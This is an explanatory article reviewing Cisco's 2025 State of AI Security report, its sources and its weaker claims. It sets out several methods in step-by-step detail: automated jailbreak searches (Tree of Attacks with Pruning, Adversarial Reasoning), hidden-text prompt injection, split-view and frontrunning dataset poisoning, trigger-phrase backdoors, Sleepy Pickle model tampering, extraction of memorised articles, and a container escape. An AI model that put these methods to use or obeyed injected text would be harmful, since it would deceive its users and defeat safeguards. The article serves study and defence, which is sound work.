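# Cisco's State of AI Security Report 2025: its claims about threats and attacks on AI models, its sources and its reception

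## What the report is, who wrote it and what it draws on

*State of AI Security* is an annual report by Cisco, the American maker of network equipment and security software, about threats to artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the policy and research that address them. The first edition came out in March 2025. Cisco announced it on or about March 20, the date on JikGuard's reprint of the announcement, *Cisco Introduces the State of AI Security Report for 2025* (2025). A second edition followed a year later. In its announcement of that edition, Cisco (2026) described the first edition's readers as security professionals, business leaders, policymakers and "the broader community."

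The Japanese version of the first edition, Cisco's *AI セキュリティの現状* (2025), has 21 pages, including the cover and list of contributors. In the English launch post, Cisco promised "a succinct, straightforward overview" of the past year, with predictions and advice.

The report's main message is that AI brings threats that conventional security products do not handle well. Cisco describes them as "not effectively addressed by traditional cybersecurity solutions" in its announcement for the Middle East, which appeared in Security MEA's *Cisco Introduces 2025 State of AI Security Report* (2025). The claim makes sense, because a virus scanner looks for malicious code and a firewall for traffic that breaks its rules, while an attack on a chatbot can be a paragraph of ordinary English.

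According to Cisco, attackers in 2024 mostly used AI to improve methods they already had, and most of the threats and weaknesses involving AI individually carried a low to moderate risk. Cisco worries that companies are adopting AI faster than they are securing it. Its advice to them still relies heavily on established practices. In the wording that Security MEA printed, access control, permission management and data loss prevention "remain critical." Cisco is therefore claiming that conventional security is insufficient, not that it is obsolete.

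### The basic terms

Most of the attacks in the report target large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Developers use guardrails to stop an LLM from giving harmful or confidential output. Some guardrails are trained into the model, so that it refuses certain requests. Others, including the ones Cisco sells, are separate filters that check the model's input and output.

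Three of the attacks are easy to confuse. As an example, a rental agency might use an LLM to answer tenants' questions and summarize the documents that landlords send in.

- Jailbreak: a visitor to the website types that he is writing a crime novel, and that his burglar must explain step by step how to open a particular door lock. The model's training should make it refuse. If the story gets him the instructions, he has jailbroken the model.
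- Indirect prompt injection: a landlord sends in a PDF with a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI system that reads the file to describe the apartment as free of mold. An employee asks for a summary and the model obeys the hidden line. The employee typed nothing unusual, and the landlord never used the chatbot.
- Data poisoning: long before the agency bought the model, someone filled a number of websites with false praise for one moving company, knowing that the developer collected training text there. The model now recommends that company to tenants who ask an honest question.

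The difference affects which defenses work. A filter on visitors' messages might catch the burglar story. It would miss the landlord's hidden line unless it also checked documents, and it could not remove what the model learned from the false praise.

Prompt injection means giving a model instructions that divert it from its intended task, either by typing them in directly or by hiding them in material the model reads. Cisco treats jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection in which the model disregards its safety training. A tenant who persuades the agency's chatbot to write a history essay has injected a prompt without jailbreaking the model, because the request doesn't bypass its safety training. Cisco adds that users can inject prompts by accident, when ordinary input triggers unintended behavior.

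Several other terms come up repeatedly:

- Attack success rate (ASR): the share of tested harmful requests for which an attack obtained the forbidden answer. The figure depends on which requests the testers chose and on how they judged the replies.
- Black-box attack: an attack that needs only the ability to send a model prompts and read its replies. The attacker does not need a copy of the model or any knowledge of its internal workings.
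- Fine-tuning: further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, usually to suit it to one field, such as law or medicine.
- Training data extraction: getting a model to repeat text that it memorized in training, which may include private or copyrighted material.
- AI supply chain: the outside models, datasets and software libraries from which an organization builds its AI systems.
- AI agent: an AI system that plans and acts through tools, such as a web browser or an email account, with little or no human direction at each step.

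### What the 21 pages contain

After a one-page summary the report has five parts of very unequal length.

| Part | Pages | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 4–10 | Attacks on AI infrastructure, the supply chain and models; criminals' and governments' use of AI; a forecast |
| Policy | 11–15 | Laws, standards and international agreements of 2024; the direction of policy in early 2025 |
| Research | 16–18 | Five studies in which Cisco researchers took part |
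| Recommendations | 19 | Six pieces of advice to companies |
| Cisco's products | 20 | AI Defense, and AI features in other Cisco security products |

The threat chapter, the longest, is organized around three concerns. The first is the security of AI systems as software, which covers the servers they run on and the components that go into them. The second is attacks specific to AI, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning. The third is the use of AI in ordinary cyberattacks, above all for social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person into giving up information or access.

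Cisco describes the policy chapter as a brief look at the trends of 2024 and does not claim that it is complete. It also warns that the facts may have changed since publication and that the chapter is not legal advice.

The research chapter is the most technical and takes up only three pages. It covers two automated ways of jailbreaking models, the effect of fine-tuning on a model's safety training, the extraction of newspaper articles from chatbots, and the poisoning of datasets that developers gather from the web. Two of the five summaries, one on jailbreaking and the one on fine-tuning, end with a call for companies to use protection that is independent of the model. The report's recommendations also end with advice to find a suitable vendor and a mention of Cisco's own product.

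### The contributors and the startup behind the research

Cisco lists seven contributors to the report. The three it lists as main contributors are Emile Antone, a product marketing manager; Amy Chang, an AI researcher; and Alie Fordyce, an engineering product manager. The other four are Hyrum Anderson, a director of software engineering; the AI researchers Paul Kassianik and Adam Swanda; and a product marketing leader.

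The researchers' Cisco profiles list experience in security and AI policy. Chang led cyber threat intelligence teams at the bank JPMorgan Chase and served as a US Navy officer. Fordyce worked on AI transparency policy at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. Anderson has a doctorate in electrical engineering and founded Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses.

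However, marketing staff had more than a supporting role. Antone is one of the report's three main contributors. By the time of Cisco's *Unpacking the State of AI Security in 2026* (2026), a webinar on the second edition, he was senior product marketing manager for Cisco AI Defense, the product that the report's summary and recommendations both promote. Research and marketing also overlap in Cisco's routine output, where Swanda and Antone share the byline on a digest of new attacks on AI models. This doesn't make any particular finding wrong, but it does mean that people whose job is to sell Cisco's product helped choose which findings to include and how to frame them.

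Cisco acquired much of its expertise in this field by buying the startup Robust Intelligence. Yaron Singer, then a Harvard computer science professor, and Kojin Oshiba founded it in 2019 to look for weaknesses in commercial AI models and protect them against abuse, according to Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities*. Cisco was already an investor before the purchase, which it says it announced on August 26, 2024. A notice in Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024) gives September 24 as the completion date. Another Cisco page gives October 2024, but the September date is safer because Cisco posted the notice when the deal closed. Anderson had been the startup's chief technology officer.

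The product came soon afterward. Cisco (2025) announced AI Defense on January 15, 2025, for release in March, the month in which the report appeared. AI Defense does two jobs:

- For companies that build AI applications, it finds the AI systems in use across their cloud services, tests models automatically for hundreds of possible safety and security problems, and filters traffic to and from running applications for prompt injections and leaks of sensitive data.
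- For companies whose employees use outside AI tools, it shows which tools they use, blocks those that the company has not approved, and watches for confidential data on its way out.

Cisco's automated testing coordinates simulated attacks using technology from Robust Intelligence, a startup it acquired. The software devises tests from incidents that Cisco's other security products have recorded and runs them on all of a customer's models and applications. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's chief product officer, told The Logic, a business news outlet, that testing a model by hand can take weeks.

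Cisco was already making the report's main argument in January, two months before the report came out, when it told customers that existing security products were unprepared for AI threats. On its sales page for AI Defense, Cisco warns of risk "that traditional cybersecurity solutions don't address effectively," almost the same wording as in the Middle East announcement. The claim is plausible, and many security specialists with nothing to sell would accept some version of it. But the 21-page report contains no experiments testing conventional security products or AI Defense against the attacks it describes, so it gives buyers no measurements for the comparison that matters most to them.

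Cisco calls the research "original," but at least two of the five studies predate its purchase of Robust Intelligence. Cisco's page about Robust Intelligence lists three of the five: the jailbreaking method Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the extraction of training data from chatbots, and the work on fine-tuning. The paper on the jailbreaking method dates from December 2023, nine months before the deal closed. The work on poisoning web datasets dates from February 2023, although Cisco describes the team as researchers from Cisco, Google, ETH Zurich and NVIDIA. Only the second jailbreaking study, which Cisco carried out with the University of Pennsylvania, is plainly later than the purchase, because Cisco says that new reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, prompted it.

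Companies in the industry often buy a research team and then present its earlier work under their own name, and this does not affect the results. Some of the experiments used models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, that were no longer the newest in March 2025. The commercial interest also predates Cisco's involvement, because Robust Intelligence was already selling protection for AI models.

### Where the claims come from

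The report is a survey of other work, with no single method or dataset of its own. Cisco did not run one test on a range of models for it or count incidents by a stated rule, and it does not explain how it chose which incidents to include. It gives its sources as links in the text, and they fall into several kinds:

- Surveys of businesses. An IBM survey of people who make decisions about information technology supplies the figure that about 60% of respondents get AI tools from open-source projects. Two other surveys, one of them Cisco's own, lie behind the opening contrast between the 72% of organizations that had adopted AI and the 13% of business leaders who felt ready to make full use of it.
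- Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, which tracks attackers and their tools. Its contribution includes an account of LLMs without guardrails, with names such as DarkGPT and GhostGPT, that sellers advertise to criminals for as little as $75 a month.
- Other security companies' blogs. Oligo Security, for instance, is the source on attacks against Ray, an open-source system for managing the clusters of processors that run AI workloads.
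- AI companies' reports on the misuse of their products. From OpenAI comes the case of accounts originating in China that used a chatbot to debug code for monitoring communications.
- Academic papers, among them a 2024 study in which an LLM exploited "one-day" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that are public knowledge but that the owner of a system has not yet patched.
- Government documents, which dominate the policy chapter. They range from the text of the European Union's AI Act to a US Treasury report on AI and cybersecurity in finance.

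Press articles and guides from non-profit bodies fill the gaps.

These sources support different kinds of claims. A misuse report from OpenAI is good evidence that someone tried to misuse a chatbot, but OpenAI sees only its own users and chooses which cases to publish. An advertisement for a criminal LLM shows that someone is offering it for sale, not that it works. A security company's blog may be the only detailed account of an attack, but the company has much the same interest as Cisco in alarming readers. An academic experiment shows that an attack is possible under test conditions, but doesn't show that criminals use it.

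Some of the outside sources are not fully independent of Cisco. Cisco says that members of its AI Defense team helped write the classification of attacks on machine learning by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It also says that it contributed to the guide to threats from AI agents by OWASP, a non-profit organization for software security. Where Cisco's categories agree with those of NIST or OWASP, the agreement therefore counts for less than it would if the sources were independent.

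The experiments in the research chapter vary as much as the sources do. Tree of Attacks with Pruning sent harmful requests to six models and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. The fine-tuning study compared one Llama 2 model with three specialized versions of it, and the extraction study tried to recover sentences from 3,723 *New York Times* and 1,349 *Wall Street Journal* articles. A 90% success rate in one study and a 22-fold increase in another measure unrelated things, so they can't be combined into an overall figure for how insecure AI was in 2024, and Cisco does not offer one.

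## Attacks on infrastructure, supply chains and training data

Cisco's threat chapter begins with attacks on AI infrastructure and supply chains, and its research chapter ends with attacks on training data. The evidence includes real break-ins, flaws that researchers found before anyone was known to have exploited them, and experiments, but Cisco does not always distinguish between them.

### The flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

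Cisco writes in the report's Japanese edition that attackers compromised NVIDIA's Container Toolkit in 2024. It links to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover*, which describes a flaw that researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found and NVIDIA fixed, but no attack.

Cloud companies usually run AI software in containers. A container holds a program and everything the program needs, and the host computer keeps it apart from its own files and from other customers' containers. NVIDIA's toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. The flaw, number CVE-2024-0132 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, is a timing error. The toolkit checks something and uses it a moment later, and a specially built container can exploit the gap. Wiz described an attack in three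 steps:

1. The attacker builds a malicious container image, the file from which a container starts, and gets it onto the target machine. He might rent space from an AI provider that runs customers' images, or trick a developer into downloading his.
2. When the toolkit starts the container, the flaw lets him attach the host's entire file system to it. He can now read the host's files, possibly including other customers' data.
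3. Among those files are sockets, through which programs give orders to the container software. Linux allows writing to a socket even when the file system around it is read-only, so he can use one to run any command on the host.

Wiz told NVIDIA about the flaw on September 1, 2024, and NVIDIA released a corrected version on September 26. That day the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rated exploitation as "none," according to MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2024-0132*. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), an entry on a vulnerability-tracking site, shows that in mid-2026 the flaw was still not on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

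One threat intelligence company, SOCRadar (2024), does tag the flaw "In The Wild," but it lists no indicators of compromise (the addresses, files and other traces that an attack leaves behind). No public evidence supports Cisco's statement that an attack happened, though an unknown attack is possible because a cloud provider might keep a break-in quiet.

Cisco probably misread a warning from NVIDIA. Its list of what the attackers might have achieved, including code execution, denial of service and data tampering, matches NVIDIA's description of what a successful exploit "may lead to."

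The flaw was still serious, and Trend Micro later found that NVIDIA's September fix was incomplete. In 2025 Wiz demonstrated another container escape in the same toolkit at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*.

### The hijacking of Ray clusters

Cisco's other example of an attack on infrastructure, which targeted Ray clusters, did happen, and attacks of the same kind were continuing in late 2026. In its original form, Ray does not check who is submitting a job, so anyone who can reach a cluster's control panel over the network can submit one that runs any command.

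Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, considers this a feature. Its documentation tells users to run Ray only on a network they control. Many users put the control panel on the open internet anyway, and some published installation guides encouraged them to. Security researchers labeled the behavior CVE-2023-48022, but Anyscale disputes that it is a vulnerability. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, still marked it as "disputed" in August 2026.

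Cisco's first-hand source is Oligo Security's *ShadowRay*. Oligo found hundreds of hijacked clusters, most of which had cryptocurrency-mining software or a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on the machine. The oldest reverse shell dated from September 5, 2023, several months before the "early 2024" date that Cisco gives. The attackers had a clear motive, since renting a single GPU machine from Amazon could cost as much as $858,480 a year.

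Cisco says that the attackers may also have reached training data and other sensitive information. This wording is cautious, since Oligo found job histories on the hijacked machines that showed attackers copying files of scrambled passwords, as well as exposed credentials for databases and for OpenAI, Slack and Stripe accounts. Oligo explains that an intruder could also have altered or stolen the models, but describes no case in which one did.

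In November 2025 Oligo's researchers reported a second campaign, by different attackers. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a job that used Ray's own scheduler to run malicious code on every machine in a cluster. The code, which a language model had probably written, used only about 60% of the processors so that the owners would not notice, and it shut down rival gangs' mining software. Oligo counted more than 200,000 Ray servers on the open internet, up from a few thousand during its first investigation. Some of these were decoys that security researchers had set up, and an exposed server has not necessarily been hijacked.

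Two further developments came in 2026:

- On August 17 CISA added a separate Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. An attacker can reach this one through the victim's web browser, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*, so keeping Ray off the open internet is not enough. Anyscale had corrected it in version 2.52.0.
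- In late October intruders got in through an exposed Ray service and installed mining software along with a doctored copy of NVIDIA's monitoring library. The library reported 0% GPU use and made up plausible temperatures, between 36 and 46 degrees Celsius. Elastic Security Labs discovered the operation, which is the subject of The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026).

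Version 2.52.0 also lets operators require a secret token from anyone who submits a job, but this setting is off by default. A security company had that default listed in the catalogue as a separate vulnerability, NIST's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). The entry is now marked as rejected, on the ground that the default fits Ray's stated security model.

The attacks on Ray are Cisco's best evidence that criminals target AI infrastructure. They are weaker evidence for Cisco's main message, that conventional security products don't handle AI threats well, because a firewall rule or a login requirement would have stopped most of the attacks on the older flaw. Conventional tools did fail to warn some users. Oligo, which sells a product that monitors running software, points out that many vulnerability scanners skip disputed entries and so never alerted Ray's users.

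Wiz concluded from the NVIDIA flaw that "old-school" infrastructure weaknesses are the immediate risk and that security teams should deal with them before futuristic attacks. This conclusion fits Ray even better. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, written for Microsoft by Gund and Maniath (2026), describes similar attacks in which intruders exploited LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and AI models, then stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

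### Models and software from public repositories

Most companies build AI systems partly from components made by others. In the IBM survey behind Cisco's 60% figure for open-source AI tools, 80% of respondents said that at least a quarter of their company's AI solutions or platforms were based on open source. IBM published the results in December 2024 as evidence about the return on AI investment. The results show how many companies would be exposed if a popular component turned out to be malicious, but the survey didn't measure how often that happens.

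A downloaded model can run an attacker's commands as soon as someone loads it. Many developers save models in pickle, a format built into Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calling a Python function with inputs supplied by the file. Pickle needs these calls to restore complicated objects, but an attacker can use one to run operating system commands when the file is loaded. A safer format could store the model as a table of numbers to copy into memory.

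Pickle attacks usually take over the computer, but Sleepy Pickle, which the security company Trail of Bits published in June 2024, targets the model. The malicious file first rebuilds a sound model, then runs a hidden function that changes it in memory. The function can alter the model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers) or intercept the text going in and out. A model that summarizes web pages could then add a link to a fraudulent site to its summaries. Because the altered model exists only in memory, inspecting the file on disk will not reveal it, though it may reveal the code that makes the change.

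Sleepy Pickle is a laboratory demonstration, and Cisco is right to call it a technique. Neither Cisco nor Trail of Bits described an attack that used it.

Malicious pickle files have turned up in public, however, and Cisco links to news coverage of one case. *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face Platform* (ReversingLabs, 2025) describes two models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. Both contained code that opened a reverse shell. The files used an unusual kind of compression, and Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them. They were also broken, but Python runs pickle instructions in order, so it ran the malicious code at the start before reaching the error. ReversingLabs reported no victims and thought the models looked more like a test of the method than an active campaign. Hugging Face removed them.

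Cisco also says that TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two best-known software libraries for building AI models, have been targets of attacks. This is right for PyTorch. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package under the name of a component that PyTorch's test version needed, and it collected files and keys from the machines that installed it. One of Cisco's links on TensorFlow leads to research by the security company Praetorian, which found that outsiders could have taken over the machines that build the library. Praetorian reported the weakness and the library's maintainers fixed it, so this case, like the NVIDIA one, is a discovered flaw rather than an attack.

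Developers have since made loading models somewhat safer. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default refused to run arbitrary functions from model files, and many developers now publish models in safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and descriptions of them. Neither change helps if the numbers are bad, as when someone has trained a model to behave normally unless its input contains a secret phrase. Cisco returned to this problem in its 2026 edition, writing that most repositories "provide no cryptographic assurance of who trained a model." IT Brew's *AI risks are getting more sophisticated* (2026) quotes this line and Cisco's Amy Chang, who says that Hugging Face and similar hosts should check models as far as they can, while companies remain responsible for what they download.

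### Poisoned training data

Cisco's evidence on data poisoning comes mainly from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. One of those colleagues, Hyrum Anderson, also contributed to Cisco's report. The paper describes two attacks that each depend on a gap in time.

Split-view poisoning works on datasets that are only lists of links. LAION-400M, for example, lists the web addresses of about 400 million images, each with a caption. Its makers looked at the images once, when they compiled the list, and each user downloads them again later. By then, some of the websites have closed and their domain names are for sale. An attacker who buys one of these domains can put any images at the old addresses, and users will download them with the original captions.

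The attack is cheap because a single domain may have hosted thousands of images. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, at $60, or 0.15 cents per image. If a domain costs $10 a year, $60 buys six, and each would have to cover about 6,700 of the listed images. The same sum would have bought 0.01% of COYO-700M, a larger dataset of the same kind.

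*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) shows that such a small share can be enough. They altered 300 of the 3 million examples in another image dataset, also 0.01%, and the trained model then misidentified a picture when they added a small patch to it. The $60 doesn't guarantee an attacker this result, because it pays for the domains but not for designing the images, and a developer who already has a copy of the dataset is safe.

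Frontrunning poisoning targets collections such as Wikipedia, where volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly. AI developers mostly use the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule. The snapshot software goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given page and edit that page just before. A volunteer may undo the edit minutes later, but the snapshot keeps it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into the snapshot copies of about 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way.

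Carlini and colleagues did not poison any datasets, although the Japanese edition of Cisco's report states that they carried out the two attacks and succeeded in poisoning ten. They write in their abstract that the attacks "could, today, poison 10 popular datasets," and the $60 figure also describes what they could have done. They bought some expired domains and counted the requests that arrived, which showed that people were still downloading the datasets, but they did not send anyone poisoned images. They also warned the datasets' maintainers and suggested defenses. A maintainer can publish a digital fingerprint of each image so that users can discard any that have changed, although this also throws out images that a website has merely resized. Wikipedia could take its snapshots in random order, or hold back recent edits until volunteers have had time to check them.

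The paper shows that an attack was feasible and estimates its price. Later work suggests that attackers may need to poison even less than 0.01% of the training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and added documents to the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

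If an attacker needs the same number of documents whatever the size of the dataset, a larger dataset gives no extra protection, and anyone could publish 250 web pages. Before this study, many researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. The result supports Cisco's concern better than the evidence Cisco had in March 2025, but it comes from a laboratory test of a fairly harmless behavior. The researchers did not know whether it would hold for much larger models or for more complicated aims, such as getting a model to write insecure code. An attacker would also have to get the pages past the filters that developers use to clean their training data.

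### Recovering training data from chatbots

Training data extraction recovers data that a model was trained on. It works best on passages that appear many times in the training data. Developers train chatbots to refuse when a user asks for the full text of a newspaper article, but Cisco's researchers found a method, which they call decomposition, that gets around these refusals.

The user first gets the chatbot to give the article's title, then asks for the article's first ten sentences one at a time. Each request appears to be for a short quotation, so the chatbot is less likely to refuse. In Cisco's example, the chatbot returned several of the opening sentences of a 2021 *New York Times* essay by Adam Grant about languishing.

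The researchers tested this on two leading models, which they called LLM-α and LLM-β, using articles from 2015 to 2023. Cisco's summary gives results only for the *Times*, although the collection also included the *Wall Street Journal*.

| Result for *New York Times* articles | LLM-α | LLM-β |
|---|---|---|
| At least one exact sentence, of 3,723 articles | 73 (2.0%) | 11 (0.3%) |
| More than 20% of the text, of the 100 articles with the best results | 6 | 2 |

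The method therefore produced no exact sentences from at least 98% of the articles. Even among the 100 most promising articles, it rarely recovered as much as a fifth of the text. Some of the sentences may also have reached the models through other websites that quoted them.

In the research chapter, Cisco concludes that decomposition can get chatbots to reproduce news articles reliably. The figures contradict this if "reliably" means that the method usually works. It could also mean that the recovered sentences were accurate, but that is true by definition because the researchers counted only exact matches. Cisco is more careful about the consequences, saying they would be far-reaching if the method proved to work on a large scale.

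Cisco is less careful in the launch post, where it says that the poisoning and extraction studies show how easily and cheaply an attacker can tamper with or steal data "from enterprise AI applications." Neither study tested an enterprise application. The poisoning study dealt with public datasets, and the extraction study with published journalism.

Later researchers recovered far more text than Cisco had. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first Harry Potter book and *1984* almost entirely, though it had not memorized most of the books they tested. They used models that anyone can download, which let them measure how likely each next word was.

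Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, showed that commercial chatbots can also give up whole books. They gave each model the opening of a book and, once it had continued the text correctly, kept asking for more. The results for the first Harry Potter book varied widely:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96% of it nearly word for word, after a jailbreak.
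- Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77% and Grok 3 about 70%, neither of which needed a jailbreak.
- GPT-4.1 produced about 4%, even with a jailbreak, before it refused to go on.

These results confirm that asking for a long text piece by piece can get past a chatbot's refusals, which matters a great deal to publishers and authors. They are less informative about the safety of a company's confidential files, because the first Harry Potter book is one of the most copied texts on the internet, while a contract or a medical record may appear in the training data once, if at all. Models can sometimes memorize rare text too, but neither Cisco's study nor the work on books measured how often an outsider could recover it.

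## Jailbreaks and fine-tuning: how models were made to ignore their safety training

Besides decomposition, Cisco's research chapter covers two programs that search for jailbreaks automatically and an experiment on whether a model's safety training survives fine-tuning. This work dates from late 2023 to early 2025, and the models it used are now outdated.

### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

People found most early jailbreaks by hand, trying one phrasing after another. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, gave the job to two language models, an attacker that writes prompts and an evaluator that judges them. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), starts from a harmful request and repeats four steps:

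1. Branch: the attacker writes four new versions of each prompt it is working on, after reading its earlier attempts and the target's replies.
2. Prune: the evaluator discards versions that no longer ask for the same thing. A request for how to cut down a stop sign, for instance, might have turned into a question about repairing one.
3. Query and score: the program sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
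4. Prune again: otherwise the program keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores and starts another round, up to a limit of ten.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested what branching and pruning contribute by removing each in turn and attacking GPT-4 Turbo. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests, with an average of 22.5 queries per request. Without branching, it succeeded on only 48%, even though they ran that version 40 times and counted a request as a success if any run succeeded.

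Without the first round of pruning, the rate was 72% and the average number of queries rose to 55.4. Pruning therefore mainly saves queries, which makes an attack cheaper and less noticeable. It also helps the search, because the program keeps only ten prompts per round and off-topic prompts can take the place of relevant ones.

Cisco's report reprints the main results, which come from 50 harmful requests per model. PAIR is an earlier automated method that TAP builds on. GCG is a white-box method, meaning it needs a copy of the model, and it produces meaningless strings of text after about 256,000 queries.

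| Target | TAP | TAP's average queries | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | – |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | – |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | – |

In the text next to this table, Cisco cites TAP's success against GPT-4 and Llama 2 as a sign that even capable models are easy to jailbreak. The table contradicts this for Llama 2, where TAP succeeded on 2 of 50 requests. Cisco's researchers chose the same model for their fine-tuning experiment because, according to Cisco's blog, earlier jailbreaking research had shown that its guardrails were strong.

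Llama 2 was still not secure. Anyone can download it, so an attacker has the access that GCG needs.

Cisco also lists transferability among TAP's dangers, since an attacker can reuse a prompt on other models. How often prompts transferred depended heavily on the model. Of 42 prompts that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo, 34 worked on GPT-4o, 6 on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2.

### Adversarial Reasoning

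TAP learns little from a flat refusal, which reads much the same whether or not the model came close to answering. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, used a more informative signal. For each harmful request they wrote a sentence with which a compliant answer might begin, and calculated how likely the target was to start its reply that way. The score, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

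loss = −ln P(compliant opening | prompt)

Suppose one prompt gives the opening a probability of one in a million, and another gives it one in a thousand. The model will probably refuse both, so a yes-or-no judge would treat them as equal failures. Their losses, 13.8 and 6.9, show that the second prompt is closer to working.

In each round, an attacker model writes 16 prompts from a set of instructions, and the program ranks them by loss. A second model explains why some prompts did better than others, and a third rewrites the instructions accordingly. The program keeps the 32 best sets of instructions so it can return to an earlier set if its current approach stops improving.

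Companies such as OpenAI do not reveal the probabilities that this method requires. To attack a closed model, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore averaged the loss on three open models and tried all the resulting prompts on the closed one.

The new attack, Adversarial Reasoning, made the most difference on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The attack succeeded on 56% of requests, compared with 20% for TAP, but its success rate was only 6% to 30% when the researchers used a single open model as a stand-in. On GPT-4o, it did no better than TAP (86% against 88%).

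The choice of attacker model can matter even more. When Sabbaghi and colleagues replaced Vicuna with the more capable Mixtral as the attacker, TAP's success rate against Llama 3 8B rose from 18% to 76%. With Mixtral, TAP also reached 48% against Llama 2 7B, compared with 4% in Cisco's table, though the two tests used different sets of requests. An ASR is therefore specific to the attack and the model tested, and a low one may only mean that the attacker was weak.

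### The test of DeepSeek R1

On January 31, 2025, Cisco published a security test of R1, the reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and attacked R1 using a method called Adversarial Reasoning. They found a jailbreak for every request, and the test cost less than $50.

Fifty requests is a small sample. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fits such a result:

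(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 50 successes out of 50, the lower end simplifies to 50 ÷ (50 + 3.84), or about 93%.

| Model | Successes out of 50 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 87–99% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 74–93% |
| o1-preview, in Cisco's test | 13 | 26% | 16–40% |
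| o1-preview, according to Sabbaghi and colleagues | 28 | 56% | 42–69% |

R1 was clearly weaker than o1-preview and probably somewhat weaker than GPT-4o, but the test doesn't show a clear difference between R1 and Llama. Teams with some members in common published the two results for o1-preview within days of each other, but the intervals for those results do not overlap. The intervals account for chance in which requests were chosen, but not for differences between attacks.

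Cisco wrote that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt," which goes beyond what the attack success rate (ASR) measures. With its standard settings, Adversarial Reasoning can try up to 240 prompts per request, and R1 may have refused many of them before one worked.

The researchers did not report how often R1 refused plain requests, and they did not have time to try any other attack on it. Cisco's launch post still presents the work as proof that reasoning models are vulnerable to "traditional jailbreaking techniques," although the attack was new and Cisco itself had said that it went beyond TAP.

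Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms," naming reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation and distillation. To test this, someone would have to train the same model with and without these methods and attack both versions. Cisco made no such comparison, and its own results point to other explanations:

- o1-preview also reasons step by step, yet it resisted best of the models in the table.
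- Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly as R1 without being a reasoning model.
- Distillation, as Cisco describes it, produces smaller models from a large one, so it could not have weakened the full-sized R1.

DeepSeek may have put less work into safety. Cisco later favored this kind of explanation for open models in general, citing "alignment strategies and lab priorities" in a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

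Several readers raised the same problems in the comments on Cisco's post. One pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o had not done much better. Another asked how confident Cisco was in its explanation and objected to the word "compromised," since DeepSeek might never have built strong safeguards. Others wanted a list of limitations and enough detail to repeat the test. The paper that followed linked to the code.

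Some readers argued that R1 was safer than its rivals because people could run it on their own computers. Running it locally does help keep data private, but it doesn't stop a company's public chatbot from giving harmful answers.
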